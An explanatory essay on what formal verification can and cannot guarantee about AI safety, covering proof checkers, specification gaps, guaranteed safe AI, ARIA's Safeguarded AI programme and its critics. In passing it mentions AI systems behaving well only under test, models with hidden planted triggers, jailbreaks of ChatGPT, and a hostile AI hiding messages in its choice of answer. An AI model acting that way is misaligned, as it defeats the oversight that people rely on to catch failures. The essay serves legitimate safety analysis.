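# What formal verification can and cannot guarantee about AI safety

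## What a formal proof establishes

Formal verification uses machine-checked logic to prove that a system, as someone has described it, has a stated property in every case the description covers. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1960s. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports its use on driverless metro trains in Paris, Airbus flight controls and the shutdown software of a Canadian nuclear plant. Some researchers want to extend it to powerful AI. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes outlawing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) unless it comes with provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, expects no such proofs in the near term for DNA synthesis machines, drones or chatbots, and considers them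 even less likely for loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it.

### A pump that never exceeds five units

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's body at a controlled rate. Take a pump whose controller, a short program, receives the hourly rate that a nurse has keyed in and passes a rate on to the motor. More than 5 units an hour would be dangerous. The specification is the precise statement of the property to prove: for every requested rate r, the output lies between 0 and 5. The implementation is the program itself:

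```
if r > 5 then output 5
else if r < 0 then output 0
else output r
```

To check that a program's output is always between 0 and 5, a tester would run it on a few values of the request r, say 0, 3, 5 and 1,000. A proof instead divides all possible values of r into cases. If r is above 5, the output is 5. If r is below 0, the output is 0. Otherwise, r is already between 0 and 5, and the output is r. The output is in range in every case, and the cases cover every number, so the property holds even for numbers no one tested.

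For a program this small, testing every input could do nearly as well as a proof, since a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values. But if the controller also took a second 32-bit input, such as the current rate, there would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

A failed proof is useful too. Suppose a programmer adds a friction correction of up to 0.2 units after the cap. The case r > 5 can now give 5.2, so the proof fails, and a verification tool can report the exact input that causes the failure. Malhotra and colleagues, some of whom work for a verification company, regard such counterexamples as the real value of the method.

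In *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada*, Jean (2025) built a software prototype of a real portable syringe driver, the T34, which has a maximum rate of 5 ml an hour. Jean wrote it in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that comes with a proof tool, and added the limit to the code as a contract, a condition for the tool to prove. The function calculates the rate by dividing the volume in the syringe by 24 hours. The tool's printed log shows proofs that the calculation cannot overflow or divide by zero, but no proof of the 5 ml limit. The contract assumes only that the volume is greater than zero, and the limit holds only if something else in the program keeps the volume to 120 ml or less. A 30 ml syringe cannot hold more than that, but the tool cannot use this fact in a proof unless someone states it in the program.

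Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that engineers should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead state which properties of which object they have verified.

### The checker and the trusted base

For software of a realistic size, the case analysis can run to thousands of steps, and people make mistakes in arguments that long. They therefore write the proofs in a proof assistant, a program that takes definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checks every step. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small core called the kernel only checks finished proofs. Elaborate automation or an AI system may search for the proof, and bugs in the search do no harm because the kernel rejects a faulty proof whatever its origin. The record that the kernel checks is called a proof certificate. It may be very hard to find, but a small, simple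 program can check it. The Lean manual recommends a stricter routine, which runs the proof through several independently written kernels, when the proof's author might be trying to cheat, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

A checked proof still depends on a trusted base, which is everything the proof does not cover but that must be correct for the proof to establish its claim. For the pump, this includes the logic, the kernel, the compiler that turns the program text into machine instructions, and the chip that executes them. *Trust*, a guide for people who rely on Lean, distinguishes a proof about a program, which depends on the kernel but not the compiler, from a claim about how the compiled program behaves, which depends on both.

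seL4 is a verified operating-system core of about 10,000 lines of code. *What the Proofs Assume*, published by its developers, lists the assumptions behind the proofs, including that some 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts. For some processors, the proofs don't assume that the compiler is correct, because an automatic tool verifies its output. The developers report no functional defects in the verified code since they completed the main proof in 2009, but they report small defects in every class of unverified code.

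*Who Watches the Watchers* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a compression library with Lean proofs. One fault was in the module that reads file headers, which had no proofs. The other was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need. Neither fault contradicted a theorem about compression. According to the Ethereum Foundation, verification is meant to reduce what people must trust to a short list of components that they can examine closely.

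### Three gaps

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) divides the subject into four levels. From top to bottom, they are the properties that should always or never be true, the specification that describes what the system does, the implementation that does it, and reality, which is what people care about. There is a gap between each level and the next, and the pump has all three gaps.

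A specification can fail to capture what people want. The hospital wants the drug to help the patient without harming them, but the specification only requires the number the controller outputs to stay between 0 and 5. If the specification's author assumed one concentration and the pharmacy supplies a solution twice as strong, the theorem is still true, but the patient gets double the intended dose. The theorem is also still true if a nurse connects the pump to the wrong patient, or to a child for whom 2 units is too much. A controller that always outputs 0 satisfies the specification and delivers no drug. The theorem is therefore a vacuous guarantee against leaving the patient untreated, meaning a proved statement that is too weak, or too detached from the system, to rule out the harm in question.

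Such mistakes occur in practice. The US Food and Drug Administration's *White Paper* (2010) on infusion pumps describes screens that left it unclear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) reports on formal requirements for a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief. A tool checked, for each of six components, whether any program could satisfy the requirements. Five passed, and the check on the component that manages the infusion exposed a subtly wrong requirement.

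A specification can also be so wrong that any claim can be proved from it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that had to translate a deliberately false step into Lean, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The system made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Every conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The equivalent for the pump would be a theorem that assumes the requested rate is both above 5 and below 0.

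A proof checker can't detect that a formal statement differs from what its author meant, because it only compares the proof with the statement. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to help people translate between ordinary and formal language and considers the loss of subtleties a manageable risk. Some care is warranted for now, because Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent's graduate-level Lean statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original 60.5% of the time. The seL4 developers still test their verified code, partly to check whether the specification matches what they intended.

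A proof can close the gap between the specification and the running code, provided that it is about the code that runs. The pump proof above did not quite meet this condition, because it treated r as an ordinary number. Computers usually store fractions in a floating-point format, which has a special value called "not a number" for the result of operations such as zero divided by zero. Under the usual rules, the tests r > 5 and r < 0 are both false for that value, so the program sends "not a number" to the motor. The proof's logic was valid, but its model of arithmetic was wrong. A proof that used the machine's own arithmetic would have failed at this input.

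Tolmach and Klaus describe the same fault on a larger scale. A research team asked the AI model Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a distributed database. Claude produced essentially the specification from the appendix of a well-known paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

A proof about one component also doesn't show that the other components are correct. In April 2025, ICU Medical began recalling 1,701 Plum Duo infusion pumps because internal testing had found a workflow that could bypass the maximum-dose alert (RecallCheck, *ICU Medical Plum Duo*, 2025). The code that compared a dose with the limit may have been correct, but proving that would not have ruled out the bypass.

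A proof about the code in an infusion pump's controller does not guarantee what the pump physically does. The controller outputs a number, and hardware has to turn that number into fluid delivered to the patient. The chip can break, the motor can turn further than commanded, and a faulty sensor can give the controller a false reading. The FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events with infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009, and its examples include housings that broke in routine use, batteries that failed early and pumps that caught fire.

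Its examples also include a "key bounce", a software defect that made a pump occasionally register a single 0 as 00. *Ambulatory chemotherapy* mentions a rate of 10 ml an hour that a pump could register as 100. The verified controller would cut that 100 to 5, which would prevent the overdose. But if a nurse keys 0.05 and the pump registers 0.005, the patient gets a tenth of the dose even though the theorem still holds.

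The seL4 developers concede that their proof's predictions no longer apply if hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray alters memory. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, written by a supporter of the method, likewise treats a proof as preventing attacks that exploit differences between the specification and the implementation, but not attacks that exploit differences between the specification and the world.

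Engineers can extend the description to include the motor, the tube and the patient, and prove things about the whole. A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to bound the risk from an AI system. The verifier is the program or procedure that checks whether the specification holds in the world model.

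### Soundness and completeness

A verification method is sound if everything it proves is true of the system as described. It is complete if it can prove everything that is true. An unsound tool might pass a controller that can exceed 5 units, and an incomplete one might fail to pass a controller that never does. In *Soundness and Completeness*, Meyer compares these errors to those of a bank screening card payments, which can let fraud through or decline an honest customer who is abroad.

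It follows from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s that no automatic tool that always finishes can be both sound and complete for programs in general. Tools built for safety usually give up completeness. Suppose the pump divides 5 units between two tubes, sending s down one and 5 − s down the other. The total is always 5. A tool that records only the range of each quantity finds that either tube may carry up to 5, computes a possible total of 10, and raises a false alarm. It will not miss a total that really is too high, because its ranges contain every value that can occur. A model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, is called a sound overapproximation. Jean also ran into a false alarm when the tool first warned of a possible division by zero in a line that divides by the constant 24.

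A sound tool's guarantee applies only to the system as described. A sound tool that modeled the controller's arithmetic with ordinary numbers would have verified the controller despite its "not a number" fault.

### Proofs, bounds, estimates and tests

Keles distinguishes proving from testing in terms of logic. A proof shows that a property holds in all cases, while a test shows that it holds or fails in at least one. A single test that produces a rate of 6 is enough to show that the controller is faulty, but a thousand tests that stay under 5 cover only those thousand cases. The proof's broader claim is also more fragile, because one mistake in a definition can invalidate it, whereas anyone can check a failing test by rerunning it.

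Parts wear out at random, so it is often impossible to prove that a physical device will never cause harm. A probability bound is a proof that the chance of harm is at most some number, given stated assumptions. Suppose the pump has two flow sensors, each of which fails in a given hour with probability at most 1 in 10,000, and it can exceed 5 units only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of an overdose in a given hour is at most 1 in 100 million. If both sensors run off one battery, the failures are no longer independent, and the proof supports only the 1 in 10,000 bound that holds for either sensor alone. The derivation is as strict as the case analysis of the controller, but the failure rate for each sensor comes from measurement, and the bound can be wrong if that rate is wrong.

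An estimate is a failure rate inferred from observations. Suppose engineers run the pump for 3,000 hours and see no overdose. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 an hour, the probability of that result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they can put the rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. More hours without an overdose would lower this bound but never bring it to zero. The calculation also assumes that future hours resemble the tested ones, which they will not if someone searches for inputs that make the pump fail.

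Dickson would find the claims made for AI "much more reasonable" if they promised only rough estimates of failure rates, but Tegmark's minimum is a quantitative bound.

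## The case that AI needs provable guarantees

Tegmark asks for a bound because an AI system's failures may not be random, as a worn motor's are. A system more capable than its makers, or a person using one, could search for the single weakness in a safeguard and exploit it every time. In *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that only mathematical proof holds against such an opponent, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

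### Hardware that checks proofs

An AI's computations harm people only when they lead to actions, which require machines such as processors, laboratory equipment and vehicles. If every dangerous machine checked a proof before acting, people would not have to know the AI's goals or how it works. The usual safety method is to fine-tune a model until its behavior fits human preferences. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this useful but inadequate, partly because malicious users can alter models that anyone can download.

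Their basic component is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. It was first used for modest tasks, such as proving that a program never mistakes one type of data for another. Suppose an infusion pump accepts new controller programs over a network, and stores its 0-to-5 specification and a small proof checker. A supplier sends a program with a proof that it meets the specification. The checker compares the proof with the program that arrived, and the pump installs the program only if every step holds. If someone alters the program on the way so that it can output 6, it can't have a valid proof, so the pump rejects it. This works even if the supplier is a stranger, a criminal or an AI. However, the pump also rejects harmless programs whose authors could not produce a proof.

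Tegmark and Omohundro want a worldwide standard under which powerful hardware runs only proof-carrying code, with stricter specifications for greater risks. Secure hardware would also control physical actions, such as a drone's takeoff, and check a formal specification before allowing them. They call this a provable contract. Other contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by fixing a voting procedure. People would write the specifications with AI help, and AI would write the programs and proofs, but not the checker.

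Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful AI systems running on this hardware will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They think the strength of neural networks is in learning algorithms, which ordinary code can then execute just as well. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that learned to add binary numbers. An automatic tool turned what it had learned into Python code, and a proof showed that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Addition is a very easy case, and Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may have to be an AGI before it can write out all its own knowledge as code, which could be too late. They propose instead that a separate AI inspect the trained network and extract the code.

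To illustrate the whole system, they take a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. A terrorist group uses AGI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it, spreads it with AI-controlled drones and publicizes the attack through social media bots. A required proof would block each stage:

| Stage | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Buying processors | Chip factories sell none without provable safety checks |
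| Running the AI | Processors in data centers execute only programs with a safety certificate |
| Designing the virus | The design AI produces only designs that are provably safe for humans |
| Making the DNA | Synthesis machines do not operate without a proof of safety |
| Spreading the virus | Drones do not fly without a proof of safety |
| Publicizing the attack | Bots cannot manipulate media without proof that they are human |

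The attackers need every stage up to the drones to succeed, so a single safeguard that worked at any of those stages would save the victims even if the others failed. But some safeguards are much harder to build than others. A processor can check a certificate with a few hundred lines of code, while a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would have to cover human biology.

Tegmark and Omohundro think that work can begin before people have formally defined harm. Some requirements are fairly easy to specify, such as that nobody can enter a computer system without valid credentials. They would secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the processors that run AI and the factories that make them. They note that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000.

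Tegmark and Omohundro base the word "only" in their subtitle on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that, because computers have a finite number of states, there must be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.

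The inference holds for a finite machine with an exact description, since one could in principle check every state. But a system can be safe even if nobody has found a proof, because the proof may be too long to find. Checking every case for a pump controller with two inputs, for example, would take 580 years. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be safe even if nobody has written down a proof. They answer that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. This supports the claim that people need to have a proof if they want certainty against such an adversary, but it does not show that they can get one.

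Tegmark and Omohundro propose drug regulation as a model for AI policy. A company must satisfy the FDA before it sells a drug, and an AI developer would likewise have to meet agreed standards, which hardware would enforce automatically. The comparison is a good argument for making developers responsible for demonstrating safety, but a weaker one for requiring proof, because drug companies rely on clinical trials, which produce estimates.

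### The limits of testing

In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues argue that estimates from testing are not enough. Their co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Some arithmetic shows the size of the problem. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its inputs and testers draw n inputs at random. The probability that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

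(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so for large n, p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is how 3,000 hours without an overdose gave a bound of 1 in 1,000 for the pump. A bound of 1 in a million requires 3 million tests without a failure. If a system handles a billion requests a day, even that bound allows up to 1,000 failures a day.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete the run about 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per million miles. Even that bound may stop holding if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

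The assumption of random sampling does not hold when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a program with two 32-bit inputs fails on exactly one of its 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible input pairs. A billion random tests would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of finding the fault. The testers would report a failure rate below 3 in a billion, which would be correct for random inputs, but an attacker who knew the faulty pair could make the program fail on every attempt.

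Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that someone can plant a trigger in a model and make that trigger cryptographically hard to detect. Testers can also miss weaknesses that nobody planted. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognize features of the test environment and behave well only there, in which case more tests of the same kind would not help.

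Before release, AI companies also rely on red-teaming, in which skilled users try to provoke unsafe behavior. Dalrymple (2024) objects in *Safeguarded AI* that people cannot try everything. Dalrymple adds that users can build deployed models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, which creates far more possibilities than any set of test questions covers. *Safeguarded AI* is the founding thesis of a research program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder.

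Dalrymple and colleagues accept that deliberate attacks, varied simulations and redundant parts can all strengthen an empirical bound. But they expect powerful AI to create situations without precedent, for which earlier tests are a poor guide. They point to the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this by calculating from models of loads and materials, without machine-checked proofs. The bridges are therefore better evidence for reasoning from a model of the world than for formal proof.

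### World model, specification and verifier

A verifier needs a world model to prove something about injuries or blackouts rather than only about a controller's outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every effect that matters to the safety specification and, where feasible, to be a sound overapproximation. The specification sets the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee, which can be a proof, a probability bound or an estimate that converges on the right answer with more computation.

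The authors grade the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Lowest level | Some levels between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | 1: black-box simulator; 3: causal models that experts fully audit; 4: models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds |
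| Specification (0–7) | None | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets; 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties; 6: hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 1: ad hoc tests; 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever; 8: a search with known coverage after a finite time; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

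According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. They regard level 9 as sufficient for formal proofs, because people only have to understand the checker. One system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

The range is so wide that "guaranteed" can mean very different things. ARIA's original program aimed for verifiers at levels 7 to 9, so its lower end fell short of what the paper calls strong. The program also aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4. At level 2, the model is machine-learned, and people only test whether it assigns enough probability to human-made models.

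Proponents of provable guarantees also see political advantages. Regulators and the public can challenge assumptions that developers have written down. Rival companies or states could check a certificate without trusting each other, much as verification helped to make nuclear treaties possible. The cost per system may also fall, because developers can reuse specifications and verification tools but would have to repeat thorough tests for each new system.

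### From proposal to permitted action

ARIA's original plan was to combine these components in a gatekeeper, a trusted component that lets an AI's output take effect only after checking a proof about it. One possible use was balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. Putting Dalrymple's workflow together with the safeguards that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for deployment, the process would run roughly as follows:

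1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, and human experts audit it.
2. The people affected agree on a specification. It might limit the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
3. An AI system proposes a controller for the grid.
4. AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model, and records it as a certificate.
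5. A proof checker, which has itself undergone formal verification, checks the certificate. If the proof is invalid, the AI receives an error message or a counterexample and tries again.
6. If the proof is valid, the controller starts work for a limited period. A shorter period leaves less to prove.
7. A runtime monitor compares readings from the grid with the model. If they disagree, a backup controller takes over and brings the grid to a safe state.
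8. At the end of the period, the controller needs a new certificate to continue. Otherwise it shuts down or switches to a safe mode.

The trusted base includes the model, the specification, the checker, the monitor and the backup controller, but not the AI that designed the main controller or found the proof. The backup matters because switching a system off can be dangerous, as with a moving self-driving car.

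If a problem has several valid solutions, a hostile AI could send a hidden message through its choice of solution. Nora Ammann, who contributed to the 2024 paper, suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only valid one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information.

### What defenders do not claim

In 2025, Ammann replied to critics of guaranteed safe AI, including Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, and set out the approach's limits. Ammann does not promise 100% safety or a solution to every AI risk. The approach suits problems that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann does not consider it promising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. The approach also offers no guarantees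 about the internal workings of large AI models.

Dalrymple's criteria for ARIA's first applications were similar. Scientists should already broadly understand the phenomenon, and small differences in starting conditions should not make the predictions unreliable. Ideally, the problem should be hard only because it has many interacting parts.

Ammann also limits the approach to a range of AI capability. The range starts where AI can do more than significantly help malicious people cause large-scale harm and current safety methods are probably no longer adequate. It ends before AI can discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. An AI with that ability could act through effects missing from every world model.

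These claims are much narrower than those Tegmark and Omohundro made in 2023. They wrote that their approach would work "no matter how superintelligent" an AI became, whereas Ammann sets an upper limit. They also thought social systems could provably comply with a specification, and their scenario included safeguards against persuasive bots. Ammann considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted every AGI in use to consist of proof-carrying code, while Ammann would keep an unverified AI and contain it behind a gatekeeper. Even in the 2024 paper they signed together, all three allowed that there may be other routes to quantitative guarantees.

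The narrower position is easier to defend, but it leaves part of the original problem unsolved. A gatekeeper on an electricity grid restricts the AI behind it, but not an AI that someone runs elsewhere without a gatekeeper. Ammann argues that many narrow applications could together reduce that risk. Verified infrastructure would limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do, and certificates that anyone can check could help rivals reach agreements.

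### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's original thesis described how gatekeepers might become universal. Dalrymple treated the choice facing AI's major players as a game. They could agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the world was safe from rogue AI, but few would agree if they expected this to take decades and produce little value. By Dalrymple's estimate, the agreement could become stable, meaning that no player would gain by breaking away alone, if the players believed that reaching safety would take less than 15 years and that the restricted AI would yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. Dalrymple put the prevailing beliefs at 30 years and 3%, and hoped that a successful program would shift them to 13 years and 6%.

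ARIA committed £59 million and planned to fund a modeling language and proof checker, a machine-learning organization to train AI to use them, and demonstrations in industry. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals dated June 25, sought applicants to run the machine-learning organization, for which ARIA had set aside £18 million.

In November, ARIA announced that it had cancelled this part of the program. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading AI models had exceeded expectations, and that many of the capabilities ARIA had meant to pay for would probably soon arrive anyway. Dalrymple had also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would reject every applicant.

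ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems. According to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. The applications were meant to show a safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat access, but that approach offers much less protection once anyone can get powerful AI without a gatekeeper.

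Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the revised thesis of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*) that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely". The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It has moved the £18 million into open-source tools that would let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software, hardware designs and scientific models. In November, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration had been a verified firewall to protect connections over the public internet between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

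By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme was inviting teams, through its funding page, to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each verified system to look for weaknesses.

ARIA has largely given up on the agreement that was supposed to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers everywhere. It did not make this change in response to failed proofs, and it is now spending more on proof tools than it had planned. Without such an agreement, verification can protect the systems whose owners adopt it, but it cannot stop other people from running unverified AI.

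In the revised thesis, Ammann assumes that AI agents can do much of the verification work without anyone trusting them blindly, but writes that how much they can contribute depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The program is therefore monitoring whether it can assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

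## The case that such guarantees are out of reach

ARIA gave up its plan for universal gatekeepers because it could no longer expect everyone to use them. Dickson had argued in August 2024 that even if every AI developer agreed to use gatekeepers, nobody could supply the proofs that the gatekeepers are supposed to check, at least for the threats that worry people most.

### Dickson's argument

No engineered system in use today comes with a proof about what it will do in the physical world. DNA synthesis machines come without a proof that they cannot make smallpox, and drones without a proof that they cannot crash. Dickson gives five reasons to expect this to continue:

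1. Proofs concern symbols. A proof covers a set of rules and the symbols they govern. At best, people will get guarantees about rough approximations of how an AI system behaves in the world, over short periods.
2. The worst threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence or a chatbot's answer will harm nobody, one would need a precise model of human bodies, minds and societies.
3. The initial data are missing. Even a perfect model needs accurate measurements of the starting conditions, and nobody can measure a human body in enough detail.
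4. AI help comes too late. AI will probably help to find proofs, but modeling and specification are harder, and Dickson expects major help with those only from superintelligent AI, if at all.
5. Proofs do not travel with machines. A proof about a machine does not show that the machine in front of you is the one it describes, so someone would have to inspect the hardware closely and continuously.

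Dickson concludes that provably safe DNA synthesis machines, drones and chatbots are not coming in the near term. Dickson then argues that proofs are even less likely to cover an AI that escapes human control, because the other threats are straightforward by comparison.

Dickson supports the claims about models and data with figures from biology. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign simulated a cell of 2 billion atoms for 20 minutes. They chose an unusually simple cell to make this possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage. Google scientists mapped a cubic millimeter of human brain, a millionth of the whole, and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of one brain would fill 1.4 billion terabytes.

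These figures matter most if a safety proof requires a full simulation. Dickson assumes it does, because nothing less would predict a new virus's effects precisely. A sound overapproximation does not need precise predictions, but it may raise too many false alarms to be useful.

The argument about AI help is weaker. Dickson takes AGI to mean AI that matches human experts, and points out that experts have already put something like millions of hours into physics, biological modeling and brain mapping without getting close. Dickson concludes that adding several orders of magnitude more experts might not be enough, but gives no particular reason why such a large increase in labor wouldn't bring success in these fields.

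Extending the argument to loss of control is also open to question, because it assumes that loss of control is harder to guarantee against in every respect. Some parts of the problem, such as making a processor run only certified programs, concern computers and don't require a model of the human body.

### The Mars lander

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. During the descent, a navigation system compared camera images with a map to work out where the lander was. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested the system's design in simulation, using random inputs within set limits. Each simulation follows one path through the design's possible behavior, and no practical number of simulations can reach every state.

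The engineers therefore also used PropCheck, a commercial verification tool. It explores every state that the design can reach in one step, then every state it can reach in two, and so on. If the search covers all reachable states without finding a violation, no permitted sequence of inputs can cause one. The resulting design did not violate any of the properties that the engineers had written down, though it is described less exactly in the account Dickson quotes as "bug-free in all legal input scenarios".

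PropCheck did not prove that the rover would land safely. The proof did not cover the parachute, the rockets or the ground. It did not even cover the lander's computer hardware, which could still have failed because of a short circuit or a defective transistor.

Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. If verification eliminated all of that, the failure rate would drop from about 50% to 40%. That estimate is optimistic, since a program can meet its specification and still fail because the specification is wrong. The comparison is also loose, because PropCheck checks digital circuit designs, although Dickson describes it as a tool for software.

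The example is good evidence that a proof about one component leaves most of a mission's risk in place. Supporters of verification make a similar point about computer security. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* compares the overall defense to Swiss cheese, even if a single module is solid. But the JPL team wasn't trying to prove a safe landing, so its work can't show what would happen if someone tried.

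### Moving the problem into the model

Hatfield-Dodds uses these methods and maintains Hypothesis, a program that about a million developers use to search for inputs that violate a stated property. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds endorses formal verification as one part of a portfolio but objects to three claims made for it. One objection is that AI models are far too large to verify. The other two apply even if nobody tries to verify the model.

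One objection is that a world model moves the safety problem without solving it. Suppose a manufacturer proves that an infusion pump never harms a patient, given a model of how patients respond to the drug. Anyone who doubted that the pump was safe now has to ask whether the model is right. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong, and why it would or would not be a problem. Hatfield-Dodds also estimates that proving DNA sequences safe for humans, as has been proposed, would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro has since replied that the synthesis machine would only have to check sequences against an approved list.

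Moving a problem into a written model can still be useful, because experts can audit the model. The objection is strongest when the danger comes from something the model leaves out, because the proof and the audit may both miss it.

The remaining objection is to plans to use AI only as a tool that writes verified software. Hatfield-Dodds considers such plans uncompetitive, because explicit software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. They are also unstable, because someone can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot.

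Omohundro answered in early 2025 that nobody has to give up machine learning, because a neural network can work behind a gatekeeper. This would work for tasks that have a formal specification, but it does little for other tasks, where a company that waits for proofs would lose to one that doesn't. On instability, Omohundro conceded that models small enough to run on a phone might soon be able to cause harm, and these would be hard to regulate through data centers.

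Around the same time, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates restrict the approach to closed, well-understood domains when discussing its feasibility but invoke the dangers of general AI when discussing why it matters, while acknowledging that these are often different advocates. The complaint fits the gap between Ammann's narrow claims and the broad ones that Tegmark and Omohundro made in 2023. Hatfield-Dodds also thought that planning for runtime monitors would be pointless if one had a guarantee. That seems wrong, because a guarantee holds only while the world behaves as the model allows, and a monitor checks whether it does.

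### A bet on a lock

In August 2024, Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, published a list of possible projects, *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*. One project was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would attempt this, or that the attempt would fail at design or manufacture, or produce a lock that someone picked. Omohundro declined, explaining that the projects were things that should happen, not predictions. Goldhaber accepted, and put up $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

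They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design with a proof that rules out mechanical picking, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three matching locks.
- If the locks exist, Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick them by the end of 2027 and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each side gives half its stake to charity.

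The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the lock must be unpickable whichever key it is made for. Attackers must be able to study the lock in advance. The team that runs the forum where the two made the bet will settle disputes.

As of early December 2026, the first deadline is less than four weeks away. Goldhaber loses unless a verified design and three locks exist by then. Goldhaber may not have expected to win, since at these stakes the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of success above 1 in 11. A loss would also be weak evidence that such a lock is impossible if nobody has seriously tried to build one.

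The discussion of the bet's terms may be more informative than the result. One participant asked what counts as picking, and whether the definition would exclude a robot arm that takes the key out of its owner's pocket. Another replied that defining "pick" is a large part of the verification problem, so they should not expect to settle it before the bet. The specification was difficult even for a lock, which has no biology and few moving parts.

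### Older doubts

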